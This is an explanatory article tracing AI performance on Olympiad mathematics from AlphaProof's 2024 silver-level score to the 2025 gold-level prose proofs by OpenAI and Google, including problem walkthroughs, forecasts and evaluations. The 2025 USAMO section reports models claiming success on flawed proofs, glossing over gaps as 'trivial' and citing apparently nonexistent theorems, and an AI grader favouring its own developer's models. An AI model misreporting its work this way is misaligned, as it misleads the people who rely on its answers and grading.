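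The answer is 2. One function that reaches it rounds a number down to a whole number and then subtracts the remainder. It turns 3.25 into 3 − 0.25 = 2.75 and −3.25 into −4 − 0.75 = −4.75, which sum to −2. For whole numbers the sum is 0, so S takes two values.

The harder part is to prove that S never takes three. A person would do it by establishing general facts about f, one after another:

1. Different inputs give different outputs. Suppose f(a) and f(b) both equal k. Setting x = y = a gives f(a + k) = a + k, and in the same way f(b + k) = b + k. Setting x = a and y = b gives either f(a + k) = b + k or f(b + k) = a + k. Both force a = b.
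2. Setting x = y = 0 gives f(f(0)) = f(0), so f(0) = 0 by step 1. Setting y = −f(x) then gives f(−f(x)) = −x, whichever equation holds.
3. Setting x = p + q and y = −f(p) now shows that f(p + q) is either f(p) + f(q) or f(p) − f(−q).
4. Swapping p and q shows that f(p + q) is also either f(p) + f(q) or f(q) − f(−p). If it isn't f(p) + f(q), the other two expressions must be equal, which means S(p) = S(q). So whenever S(p) and S(q) differ, f(p + q) = f(p) + f(q).
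5. Suppose S(p) and S(q) are different and neither is 0. By step 4, S(p + q) = S(p) + S(q), which differs from S(q). Step 4 therefore also applies to p + q and −q, and gives f(p) = f(p + q) + f(−q) = f(p) + S(q). So S(q) = 0 after all, a contradiction.

Each step is school algebra. The hard part is knowing which facts to aim for, since the question gives no hint of step 3 or step 4. Only five of 609 contestants solved it completely.

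AlphaProof took another route. According to Epoch AI, it applied the defining property again and again, producing a long, tedious analysis of cases. The property suits this approach because it offers two equations, so every use of it can split the proof into two cases. A person soon loses track of the cases, but Lean keeps track of them all, and a search that runs for days has time for many dead ends. None of the seven solutions to problem 6 in the organisers' guide for markers resembles AlphaProof's.

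Epoch AI concluded that the feat probably didn't represent an important capability, since most interesting mathematics can't be done by this kind of grinding. That may be slightly harsh, because a complete proof must also show that a limit of 1 is too low. To show this, AlphaProof needed a function like the rounding example above, which substitution alone does not produce. Gowers said in DeepMind's announcement that it was "very impressive" for the program to find such a non-obvious construction, though it is unclear from the announcement which construction he meant.

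The proofs also look very different from human ones in their details. Lean users went through them in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), a chat thread opened by Eric Wieser, one of AlphaProof's developers. Floris van Doorn, a Lean expert, found that the proof for problem 2 begins with an induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. Induction proves a statement for all whole numbers by going from each one to the next, so applying it to 12 is pointless. The proof then solves the whole problem inside the first case of the induction. Kim Morrison, another participant, took such oddities as a sign that AlphaProof had learned mostly by playing against Lean, and much less by imitating human proofs.

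### The two combinatorics problems

In Problem 5, three attempts are enough for Turbo the snail to cross the grid, even though it has more than 2,000 rows. On the first, Turbo walks along the second row until it finds that row's monster. No two monsters share a column, so the rest of that column is safe, and Turbo only has to enter it below the monster. It can go down the neighbouring column on the left or right and step sideways in the third row. The third row has only one monster, so at most one of these two routes can fail. (If the first monster is at the edge of the grid, Turbo needs a different route, but three attempts are still enough.) Two attempts aren't always enough, because Turbo may hit a monster on first entering the second row, and then another on first entering the third.

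About 200 contestants found a solution like this. Brute force is hopeless because the number of ways to place the monsters has more than 5,800 digits. A program could play the game on small grids and guess a good strategy, but as Wieser pointed out in the chat, the guess becomes a proof only if it covers everything the opponent might do.

Problem 3 starts with a finite list of positive whole numbers. Each new term then counts how often the previous term has appeared so far. A list that starts with a single 1 continues 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 1 and so on. The terms in even positions are all 1, while those in odd positions keep growing. The contestant must prove that, for any starting list, the terms in the odd positions, the even positions or both eventually repeat in a cycle. A computer can quickly produce millions of terms, but no finite number of them can prove that a cycle continues for ever.

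Epoch AI saw no way to grind out either problem. Contestants had to understand some deeper structure or they made no progress.

Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024) suggested another possible explanation, that these problems are hard to express in Lean. The experts failed to translate problem 5 on the first day. The automatic translator got only 33% of its combinatorics test problems right, compared with 81% in algebra, so AlphaProof probably had less good combinatorics material to practise on. But translation can't fully explain the weakness, because AlphaProof also did badly on past combinatorics problems that experts had translated with care. With training on variants, it proved 75.7% of the number theory problems, 72.6% of the algebra problems and only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

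In 2024, a problem's subject, not its difficulty for people, predicted whether the AI systems would solve it. Forty times as many contestants solved problem 5 as problem 6, but of the two, AlphaProof solved only problem 6. A student who could solve problem 6 would probably have a good chance at problem 5 too. AlphaProof's seven points on problem 6 are much weaker evidence of wider ability than a student's would be, because it used a method that no student could have used.

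### What observers concluded in 2024

The mathematicians who commented that summer mostly discussed what such provers would do for mathematics. Gowers was among the more hopeful. He granted that students with as much time would have scored higher, but wrote in posts quoted by *Scientific American* that the methods were not limited to Olympiads. He thought mathematicians might soon have a program that could answer a wide range of questions for them, and that it was "hard to say" whether this would make them redundant. He told *The New York Times* that if DeepMind could solve some hard IMO problems, "a useful research tool can't be all that far away".

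Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, brought that quotation to the Lean chat and disagreed with it. Asked whether AlphaProof could already help with research, he said no. He called the IMO "child's play compared to research mathematics", where an advance can take months or years. One reason he gave was that a small, well-defined list of techniques is enough for every IMO problem, while research has no such list.

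Buzzard suspected that the disagreement came partly from their working in different fields. Gowers had recently helped to prove a conjecture that was easy to state in Lean. In Buzzard's own area, Lean did not yet have the definitions needed to state the interesting conjectures. Hubert and colleagues later acknowledged a similar limit, which is that AlphaProof works with a fixed library of concepts, while research also requires people to create new ones.

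Morrison thought research uses were much closer than Buzzard did. A mathematician working on a large problem often wonders whether some smaller statement is true, and a machine's proof of it would be useful even if nobody could understand it. Another participant replied that Google's three days of computing would take much longer on an ordinary mathematician's laptop.

Gowers and Morrison were both right about the direction of progress, since AI systems were proving research results in Lean within about two years. But AlphaProof's score was only part of their evidence. Gowers's argument depended on the breadth of AlphaProof's training, and Morrison's on knowing what mathematicians need. Buzzard's facts about the contest were also correct, but he may have been wrong to treat the difference between contest and research mathematics as a measure of how long machines would take to get from one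 to the other.

He admitted that it was hard to name a test that would convince him. A machine asked to prove a known theorem might have seen the proof. He said "everyone knows this is ridiculous" about asking it to prove something unknown, such as the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The mathematician Will Sawin suggested a public list of 573 open problems from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős as a middle course. People solve some of these problems every year. Myers did not expect AI to solve many open problems yet, but he guessed that any list of a thousand would include a few with simple solutions that humans had overlooked.

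Terence Tao, also a Fields medalist, made a narrower claim. In a post he described as preliminary impressions, he called the result great work that again shifted expectations of which benchmark challenges were within reach of AI. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing systems, so his claim does not cover research or reasoning in general.

Claims about AI as a whole came mainly from commentators. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, rated AlphaProof the most important AI news of the year so far. It contrasted the system with the best chatbots of the time, which miscounted the letters in "strawberry" and ranked 9.9 below 9.11. The contrast was fair, but AlphaProof could produce only Lean code, so it couldn't have answered those questions in conversation either. Its result did not imply the other abilities an employer might assume a human medalist has.

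Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, went furthest. His *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024) praises both systems as examples of the approach he had advocated for decades, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. It also calls the human translation of the problems "a kind of cheat". Both claims hold up well for the two provers, although "cheat" is too harsh.

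The same essay makes the much broader claims that language models had reached a plateau, that they could not check their own work, and that human-level general AI could not be reached without symbolic machinery. The 2024 result gave these claims little support. It showed that a language model could solve hard problems with a proof checker, not that it needed one to do so. Within a year, general language models wrote gold-level proofs in ordinary prose, without Lean to check them.

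Google DeepMind said in its announcement that, besides the two provers, it had tried a third system on the 2024 problems. This system was built on Gemini and read the problems in plain language, without needing them translated. The company gave no score for it and said only that the results "showed great promise".

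## August 2024 to early July 2025: weak proofs and the last forecasts

In the year after the silver-level score, general language models became very good at contest questions with numerical answers but stayed poor at proofs. Forecasts for the 2025 Olympiad therefore depended on how soon the models would learn to write proofs and whether Google would enter AlphaProof again.

### Training on short answers

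The usual measure of progress was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying round for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. It has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the September 2024 announcement of the reasoning model o1, gives these scores on the 2024 exams:

| Model | One attempt per question | Most common answer of 64 attempts |
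|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an ordinary language model | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview, an early version of o1 | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

(The main text of the announcement gives GPT-4o's score as 12%.) o1 reached 93% when it made a thousand attempts at each question and a trained scoring function ranked them.

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* reports how models from early 2025 did on questions from the AIME and two similar contests that are at least as hard. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini both scored 85%. By that summer, all but four of the 105 problems had been solved by at least one model.

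Reinforcement learning suits such contests well because software can grade an attempt by comparing its final answer with the known one, without anyone reading the reasoning. The developer needs a large set of problems with known answers. The model works through them, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

One question from the 2025 AIME asks where the parabola y = x² − 4 meets a copy of itself rotated by 60° around the origin. Language models work out the equation of the rotated curve, combine it with the original and solve the resulting fourth-degree equation. A quick student notices that the parabola is symmetric, so rotating it has the same effect as reflecting it in a certain line. The intersection point must lie on that line, so finding it takes only a quadratic equation. In training, both methods earn the same reward as a lucky guess.

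The problem about Turbo the snail, where the answer is three attempts, illustrates the trouble with this reward. Epoch AI gave it to xAI's model Grok 4 ten times. Several times the model answered "three", but with a strategy that doesn't work. In that strategy, Turbo uses two attempts to find the monsters in two neighbouring columns and then zigzags between them, which is impossible if the monsters are diagonally next to each other. Software that checked only the number would have marked these answers correct, and training on them would have reinforced the bad argument.

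### The 2025 USA Olympiad

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has the same format as the IMO and is about as difficult. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave leading reasoning models the six problems of the March 2025 USAMO within hours of the problems' release. They told the models in the prompt that human judges would grade the answers and deduct marks for skipping important steps. Each model attempted each problem four times.

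The four graders had all been on their country's IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. They wrote their own marking schemes, since the official ones are not public, and practised on three problems from 2024. Two of them independently marked each solution from 0 to 7, without knowing which model had written it.

All six models in the first round scored below 5%. They made 144 attempts between them, and not one was a complete proof. Petrov and colleagues later added five more models, whose solutions were not fully anonymous. They also asked o3-mini, one of the models in the test, to grade everything with the marking scheme and a correct solution in front of it:

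| Model | Round | Human graders (out of 42) | o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | Later | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Later | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| o3 | Later | 9.1 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | Later | 8.0 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original | First | 2.0 | 19.3 |
| Grok 3 | Later | 2.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | First | 1.8 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 | First | 1.5 | 19.0 |
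| QwQ | First | 1.2 | 23.8 |
| o1-pro | First | 1.2 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | First | 0.9 | 19.5 |

People who fail to solve an Olympiad problem usually know it, but the models almost always claimed success. Petrov and colleagues mention only two exceptions, both attempts by o3 at problem 2. The most common error was a gap in the logic. o3-mini often called a step "trivial" when the whole proof depended on it. Models also asserted that patterns they found in small cases always hold, which can give the right answer but doesn't prove it. Most models tried the same wrong approach in all four attempts. When it was stuck, Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to cite theorems that don't seem to exist, and it did so in every attempt at problem 6. The models' algebra and arithmetic were mostly correct.

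Some of these errors seem to result directly from training. Developers usually tell models to put the final answer in a box so that software can find it. Problem 5 asks for all whole numbers k that make a certain expression a whole number, and the answer is every even number. QwQ, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, worked this out but wrongly concluded that the answer must be a single whole number, so it put 2 in the box.

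The last column of the table suggests why developers couldn't simply use one model to reward another for good proofs. o3-mini gave its highest mark to QwQ and ranked the best model ninth out of eleven. Training against such a grader would have taught models to write convincing but wrong proofs. o4-mini was a much better grader, but it favoured solutions from OpenAI's own models.

Petrov and colleagues concluded that rigorous Olympiad proofs would require substantial advances. They were right about the models available in March, and they didn't say how long the advances would take. The test had only six problems, so it couldn't separate models with similar scores. But the difference between the top four and most of the others is too large to be chance. The top four got nearly all their points from the two easiest problems.

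### Deep Think and the polynomial problem

In May 2025, Google previewed Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think, a stronger mode of its model. Google's *Gemini 2.5* says that Deep Think considers several hypotheses before it responds, and calls its USAMO score impressive. Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think* (2025) gives the score as 49.4%, which is almost 21 points, or three solved problems. Google marked the proofs itself, but it published the most important one, for problem 2. That problem has a MOHS rating of 30, higher than any of the five problems that language models solved at the IMO in July.

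Problem 2 is about a polynomial whose roots are all different and none of them zero. For some k smaller than the polynomial's degree, every polynomial of degree k that divides it has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The contestant must prove that at least one of the roots is not a real number. One proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that all the roots are real, and pick k + 1 of them. Leaving out one at a time gives k + 1 divisors of degree k.
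2. Each divisor has a zero coefficient. It can't be the first or the last, so there are only k − 1 places for it. Two of the divisors must therefore have a zero in the same place.
3. These two divisors have all but one of their roots in common. Comparing them shows that the polynomial built from the common roots has two zero coefficients in a row.
4. A polynomial whose roots are all real and not zero can't have two zero coefficients in a row, which is a known fact. So the supposition was wrong.

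In March, Claude 3.7 found the comparison in step 3, then wrote that "continuing this logic" would make all the coefficients zero, which is impossible. But the comparison gives only two zeros, and the proof lacked the fact in step 4. The model averaged half a point out of 7 on this problem.

Greg Burnham, who writes about AI and mathematics for Epoch AI, had argued in March that models like o3-mini already had much of what they needed to solve this problem, and that small improvements would be enough. Claude's attempt fits that description. It also suggests that a score near zero can badly understate how close a model came to a solution, because Olympiad graders give so few points for a proof with a gap.

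Contamination is another possible explanation for the better scores that spring. A commenter on the prediction site Manifold hinted that newer models might have seen the USAMO problems in training. Petrov and colleagues count Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models released before the problems were public, but o3, o4-mini and the May version of DeepSeek-R1 came out afterwards, so contamination could explain some of their points. It is also hard to rule out for Deep Think.

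xAI then reported 62% for Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok 4 that runs several copies at once. This meant three solved problems and, in some attempts, most of the marks on the two hardest. Again the company did its own marking. Burnham, whose evaluation xAI had paid for, read its best solutions to the hard problems and found serious errors in both. One of those problems asks for a way to share cupcakes among people so that everyone is satisfied. The model had proved that this is possible if you may cut the cupcakes up, which the problem doesn't allow.

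### Burnham's forecast

Burnham published his forecast with Epoch AI shortly before the contest on 15 and 16 July. He treated AlphaProof and language models separately:

| Outcome at the 2025 IMO | Probability |
|---|---|
| A system like AlphaProof reaches gold level, if Google releases a result | 70% |
| A system like AlphaProof solves something creatively | 5% |
| A language model solves three problems | 60% |
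| A language model finds a creative solution, or solves problem 3 or 6 | 5% |

The 70% came mostly from the make-up of the exam. AlphaProof had been a little unlucky in 2024, because both problems it missed were hard combinatorics. Eight of the last ten Olympiads had at least one such problem, but only three had two as hard as the snail problem. In a more typical year, AlphaProof could solve five problems and reach gold without any new ability.

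For language models, he started from what they could already do. The best could solve the two easiest USAMO problems, though none solved the geometry problem every time. Deep Think had also solved a third. He had seen no sign of creativity, and o4-mini had failed the snail problem all 100 times he tried it.

He advised ignoring the colour of the medal until one had seen which problems a system solved and how. Suppose a language model can solve the two easy problems and any medium problem that resembles the polynomial one, but none that resembles the snail one. The same model would score 28, which was enough for gold in three of the previous ten years, if the jury chose two medium problems of the polynomial kind, and 14 if it chose two of the snail kind.

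He thought an AlphaProof gold would mean little, which fits his forecasts of a 70% chance of gold and a 5% chance of creativity. Even if a creative system were certain to reach gold, a gold would raise the chance that the system was creative from 5% to at most about 7% (5 divided by 70). He would learn more from a gold or silver by a language model, since it would mean that these models had learned to write proofs. He expected that to help mathematicians, but it was not clear that it would do more. Creative solutions would matter most, because they would suggest that AI can go well beyond its training data, in science as well as in mathematics.

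To find out, Burnham planned to compare the AI solutions with the organisers' guide for markers, which is meant to cover every reasonable approach. A solution missing from the guide would more likely be tedious than brilliant. He would also check whether the solutions relied on obscure knowledge. One USAMO problem was related to Gabriel graphs, which language models recognised but probably no contestant knew about. He would learn little from geometry problems, because language models turn them into coordinates and pages of algebra. Petrov and colleagues had found the same on the USAMO geometry problem, where all nine correct solutions relied on calculation.

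The argument is good, but "creative" is hard to define, and Burnham admitted that you know a grind when you see it. Problems 3 and 6 are also an unreliable proxy for creativity, because problem 3 is sometimes fairly easy, as it was in 2025.

### The odds before the contest

Andy Jiang made a similar forecast in the Lean community's chat on 28 June, in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025). Jiang expected 8 to 21 points from the best general language models and more than 30 from Google's internal system. Others in the chat doubted that Google would take part. Patrick Massot, a mathematician, had heard that the AlphaProof team wasn't interested, because a gold medal would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure.

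The Manifold prediction market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad 2025?* accepted any AI system, public or private, with proofs in Lean or in prose. The system had to keep to the contestants' time limits and stay off the internet, and reliable publications had to report the result by 20 August. The odds were 52% in the spring, 38% some time after the middle of June, and 43% after a few more people had traded. One person who followed the market recalled that the odds were near 50% a week before the result and fell to about 26% as no company gave any sign of trying.

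The Manifold question about Christiano's bet with Yudkowsky, which required one of them to acknowledge a gold, stood at 45% at one point in 2025. Prices on real-money markets were lower, but the terms were stricter. In Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, a share that would pay a dollar cost 30 cents. The IMO Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm behind a prize for open models, had to verify the result, so a private system might not have counted. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* had only 15 forecasters, and their median date was November 2025.

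Manifold's 38% is compatible with Burnham's 70%, though it looks much more pessimistic. Burnham assumed that Google would release a result, and he allowed AlphaProof to take days to get it. If AlphaProof had been the only route to gold, the Manifold odds would imply a chance of about 54% that Google would both publish a result and meet the time limit.

Kevin Buzzard was nervous about the coming announcements. Companies could choose their own Lean translations, mark their own proofs, pick the best of a hundred attempts, or keep quiet if they did badly. He had suggested an official Lean translation to the organisers but got no reply. He also noted that people might have a lot of money riding on his opinion of whether an AI had met the Grand Challenge.

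## July 2025: the gold-level scores and how they were reached

On Saturday 19 July 2025, soon after the IMO's closing ceremony in Australia, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's problems. On Monday, Google announced the same score for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. Both systems solved problems 1 to 5 completely and scored zero on problem 6. They read the official problems and wrote their proofs in prose within the contestants' two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet access, Lean or other tools. A year earlier, AlphaProof had needed days per problem and relied on people to translate the problems into Lean.

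The score was exactly the gold cutoff, and 26 contestants did better, as Marcus and Davis pointed out.

### What the companies disclosed

Neither company published a technical description with its result. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) covers Google's method in a few sentences. OpenAI's researchers gave some details in posts and in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

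| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, with methods meant for any subject | New reinforcement learning methods, using data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving |
| Test-time compute | Hours of reasoning, partly in parallel, with a "multi-agent component" | Several possible solutions explored at once and combined |
| Past solutions | High-quality mathematical data in training, nothing to look up during the exam | A curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems |
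| Hints | No instructions specific to the IMO | General advice on how to approach IMO problems |
| Markers | Three former IMO medalists hired by OpenAI | IMO coordinators (the official markers) |

The most important method was OpenAI's training on hard-to-verify tasks. Earlier training had relied on final answers that software could check, which left models good at the AIME but poor at proofs. Alexander Wei told interviewers that progress on tasks without such a check first made the team optimistic. The team had developed the ideas about six months before the contest, and three people spent two months on the final push. Wei didn't explain how the training rewarded a good proof.

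Google's team later said that a set of Olympiad problems with detailed marking guidelines had been crucial to that side of the work, and that automatic graders built on Gemini agreed well with human markers. If so, Google had overcome the problem of unreliable automatic graders that Petrov and colleagues encountered in March.

Google's hints and its collection of solutions probably gave Deep Think little advantage. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* reports that Vinay Ramasesh, a member of the team, said Deep Think reached the same score without the IMO material or the special instructions.

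The amount of computation each system used remains unknown. OpenAI's researchers said only that their model worked for hours, whereas o1 had worked for seconds.

### Who marked the proofs

OpenAI had not entered the contest, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Three medalists each marked every proof for OpenAI, and all three had to agree on the score. Google's claim was stronger because IMO coordinators "officially graded and certified" its solutions by the criteria they used for students, according to Luong and Lockhart, who also quote the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score of 35 points.

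Some of the people who marked the students' work objected to calling the grading of AI solutions "official". *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, published anonymously, describes representatives of AI companies walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to judge solutions on the spot. Students' marks come from much slower consultation. In *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), another volunteer marker, called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". Neither writer names the companies at the party.

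The marks are fairly reliable, because both companies published their proofs. One reader who checked both companies' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 expected full marks for all of them. But the scores were exactly on the gold cutoff. Luong argued that nobody could claim a medal without using the organisers' unpublished marking guideline, and that one lost point would have meant silver. Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* wrongly reports this as if OpenAI had lost a point.

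Nobody outside the companies checked how the systems produced the proofs. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Dolinar says the IMO cannot validate what methods were used, how much computation was used, whether humans helped, or whether the results can be reproduced. Google's announcement includes a similar caution, so the coordinators' approval covers only the text of its proofs.

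The companies also disagreed about when to announce their results. sragavan99 complained that one of them had posted its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown, who replied that an IMO board member had asked the company only to wait until after the ceremony. Google said it had respected a request to wait for independent verification as well. Brown added that the IMO had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to a formal version of the contest, in Lean, but OpenAI had declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language.

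### The formal-proof entries

Two other companies did use Lean. Harmonic, a mathematical AI start-up, entered a system called Aristotle, which proved the same five problems. According to *Aristotle* (2025), people translated the problem statements into Lean by hand, which was the only human contribution to the formal work. The system translated the many intermediate results it needed. When a problem asked for a number, a language model with basic mathematical software first proposed candidate answers. AlphaProof had worked under much the same conditions in 2024.

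ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, used two programs. Seed-Prover wrote proofs in Lean, and Seed-Geometry combined a neural network with a rule engine, as AlphaGeometry did. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes how the developers shortened the geometry program's language by turning common sequences of ruler-and-compass steps into single commands, so the network and the engine both had less to process. ByteDance first announced a silver-level score, with four complete proofs, and finished a fifth proof after the contest.

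Language models writing proofs in prose and specialised systems writing them in Lean solved the same five problems. This suggests that the choice of problems affected the scores at least as much as the choice of method.

### The six problems

The table combines Chen's MOHS ratings with the comments that Burnham made for Epoch AI after reading the published solutions.

| Problem | Area | MOHS | What a person needs to see | What the two language models did |
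|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | One of the lines must run along a side of the triangle | Reached the same conclusion with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | No single insight; it takes a long grind | Ground it out |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Substituting prime numbers gives away the structure | Took the same route as people |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | A direct approach with a fair number of cases | Took the same route as people |
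| 5 | Algebra | 15 | The obvious approach works | Took the same route as people |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | A surprising arrangement, then a long proof that nothing beats it | Didn't solve it |

The two solutions to problem 2 differed more than the table shows. Marcus and Davis found that Google's was a classical geometric proof of the kind the setters must have had in mind. OpenAI's model turned the diagram into equations and produced more than 300 lines of algebra. They also thought OpenAI's answers to problems 1 and 4 were correct but longer and less well organised than Google's.

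#### Problem 1

Problem 1 concerns a triangle of dots with n dots along each side, where n is at least 3. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle. The contestant must find how many lines can be sunny when n lines together pass through every dot. The possible numbers are 0, 1 and 3, whatever n is.

There are 3n − 3 dots on the edge of the triangle. A line that doesn't run along a side can pass through at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n. If n is 4 or more, that isn't enough, so one of the lines must run along a side. Deleting that line and its dots leaves a triangle of the same kind, one size smaller, with one line fewer and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this reduces every case to n = 3, which has six dots and three lines.

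You can easily cover the six dots with three lines of which none, one or all three are sunny. Exactly two is impossible. A sunny line covers at most two dots, so the third line must cover at least two. If it covers a whole side, any two of the three remaining dots lie on a line parallel to a side, so two sunny lines can't cover them. If it covers only two dots, the remaining four are a whole side and the opposite corner. One of the other two lines would then have to cover two dots on that side, so it wouldn't be sunny.

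A person can see at a glance that removing one side of the triangle leaves a smaller triangle. Chen's solution covers this step in one sentence, while both language models used paragraphs of algebra to prove it. Burnham's explanation is that the models have nothing like human spatial intuition and need extra thinking time to compensate.

In the discussion of *A brief perspective*, one reader who had solved the problem was more generous and thought OpenAI's answer was very human. The same reader found Google's approach less intuitive but neater, because it proved a general result that also ruled out two sunny lines. No model available to the public at the time could solve the problem, although it was the easiest of the six for people.

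#### Problem 3

Problem 3 is usually one of the two hardest problems. Chen, who marked it, got up at 5 a.m. to try it and had written a full solution by 6. He normally feels lucky to solve a problem in that position within four and a half hours, so he knew at once that the medal cutoffs would be high.

The problem considers functions f from positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers for which f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for every a and b. The contestant must find the smallest c such that f(n) is at most c times n for every such function and every n.

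The condition holds for all a and b, so setting both to n shows that f(n) divides n^n. Trying prime numbers shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the second case, suppose an odd prime r divides f(n). Setting a = n and b = r shows that r divides r^n − 1, which is impossible, so f(n) is a power of 2. Setting b = 3 shows that f(n) divides 3^n − 1, and the largest power of 2 that divides 3^n − 1 is at most four times the largest one that divides n. Hence f(n) is at most 4n. Some functions with f(4) = 16 satisfy the condition, so c = 4.

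Both language models followed this route with small variations. OpenAI's version of the step about r ends with "impossible. So cannot." All of the OpenAI model's proofs are in this clipped style, which Wei called "a little atrocious". The team could have had ChatGPT tidy them up, but published the originals for transparency. Marcus and Davis thought the style was so unlike that of other language models that it cast doubt on OpenAI's description of the system as general.

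#### Problem 6

In problem 6, Matilda places rectangular tiles on a 2025 by 2025 grid of squares. The tiles may differ in size but can't overlap, and every row and every column must have exactly one uncovered square. Contestants must find the smallest number of tiles she needs.

The natural idea is to leave the diagonal uncovered and fill the two halves with strips, which takes 2,024 tiles on each side, or 4,048 in all. On a grid of four by four, the same idea takes six tiles. But five are enough. In this arrangement each letter is a tile and each dot is an uncovered square:

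```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

On the full grid, a larger version of this pattern brings the total down to 2,112. Finding it is hard, and proving that no arrangement does better is much harder. Burnham had said the hardest Olympiad problems demand abstraction, creativity and a long chain of steps, and he thought this one demanded a lot of all three. Only six of the 630 contestants solved it completely, and 55 others got some points.

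In one failed attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 4,048 and tried to prove that no fewer tiles would be enough. Its proof relied on the assumption that every tile lies either entirely to the left of the uncovered squares in its rows or entirely to the right. Tile C above is a counterexample, since it is to the left of the uncovered square in the second row and to the right of the one in the third. The assumption excludes the arrangements that use fewer tiles.

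OpenAI's researchers used a lot of computation on problem 6, and their model returned "no answer". Wei thought that such problems require leaps of insight, while the models do better on problems that break up into many small steps. The researchers were still pleased, because earlier models had nearly always reported success. Brown said cautiously that the new model reported its failures "at least more frequently".

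### How close the public models were

MathArena, a project run by many of the researchers who had tested models on the USA Olympiad in March, gave the IMO problems to public models as soon as they were available. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, describe the method. For each answer, a model wrote 32 solutions and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament. Human judges marked the winner. Each model went through the whole procedure four times, with these average scores:

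| Model | Total | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (released after the contest) | 16.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| o3 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

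A bronze medal required 19 points, so the best model available at the time of the contest fell well short of any medal, even with 32 tries at each problem. A judge who looked at some of the discarded solutions estimated that the scores would have been below 10% without the tournament. One run through the exam with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about $108.

These figures make the gold-level scores look like a big jump. But Huang and Yang, two researchers working outside the companies, soon got five solutions out of Gemini 2.5 Pro itself without any further training. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, explain that the model can think for at most 32,768 tokens (word fragments) per request, and that it nearly always used them all up before finishing an Olympiad problem. So they divided the work into several requests:

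1. The model writes a solution. The instructions stress rigour and tell it to report partial results if it can't finish.
2. It reviews and improves the solution, with a fresh allowance of tokens.
3. In a new request, it acts as a marker and lists every problem it finds, separating outright errors from steps that merely lack justification.
4. It checks that list for false alarms, then revises the solution.
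5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the solution passes the marking five times, or until it is clear that the errors won't go away.

In the first version of the experiment, the instructions suggested induction for problem 1 and coordinates for problem 2. These hints were real help, because someone had chosen the methods after seeing the problems. Huang and Yang later removed both hints and still got proofs, but needed more computation. The procedure also solved the same five problems with Grok 4 and GPT-5, and failed on problem 6 with all three models.

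Huang and Yang are unlikely to have tuned their procedure to these six problems, because it also did well on another contest. After they released their code, MathArena ran it on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd among 434 participants. With the procedure, it scored 94.5% and would have placed third.

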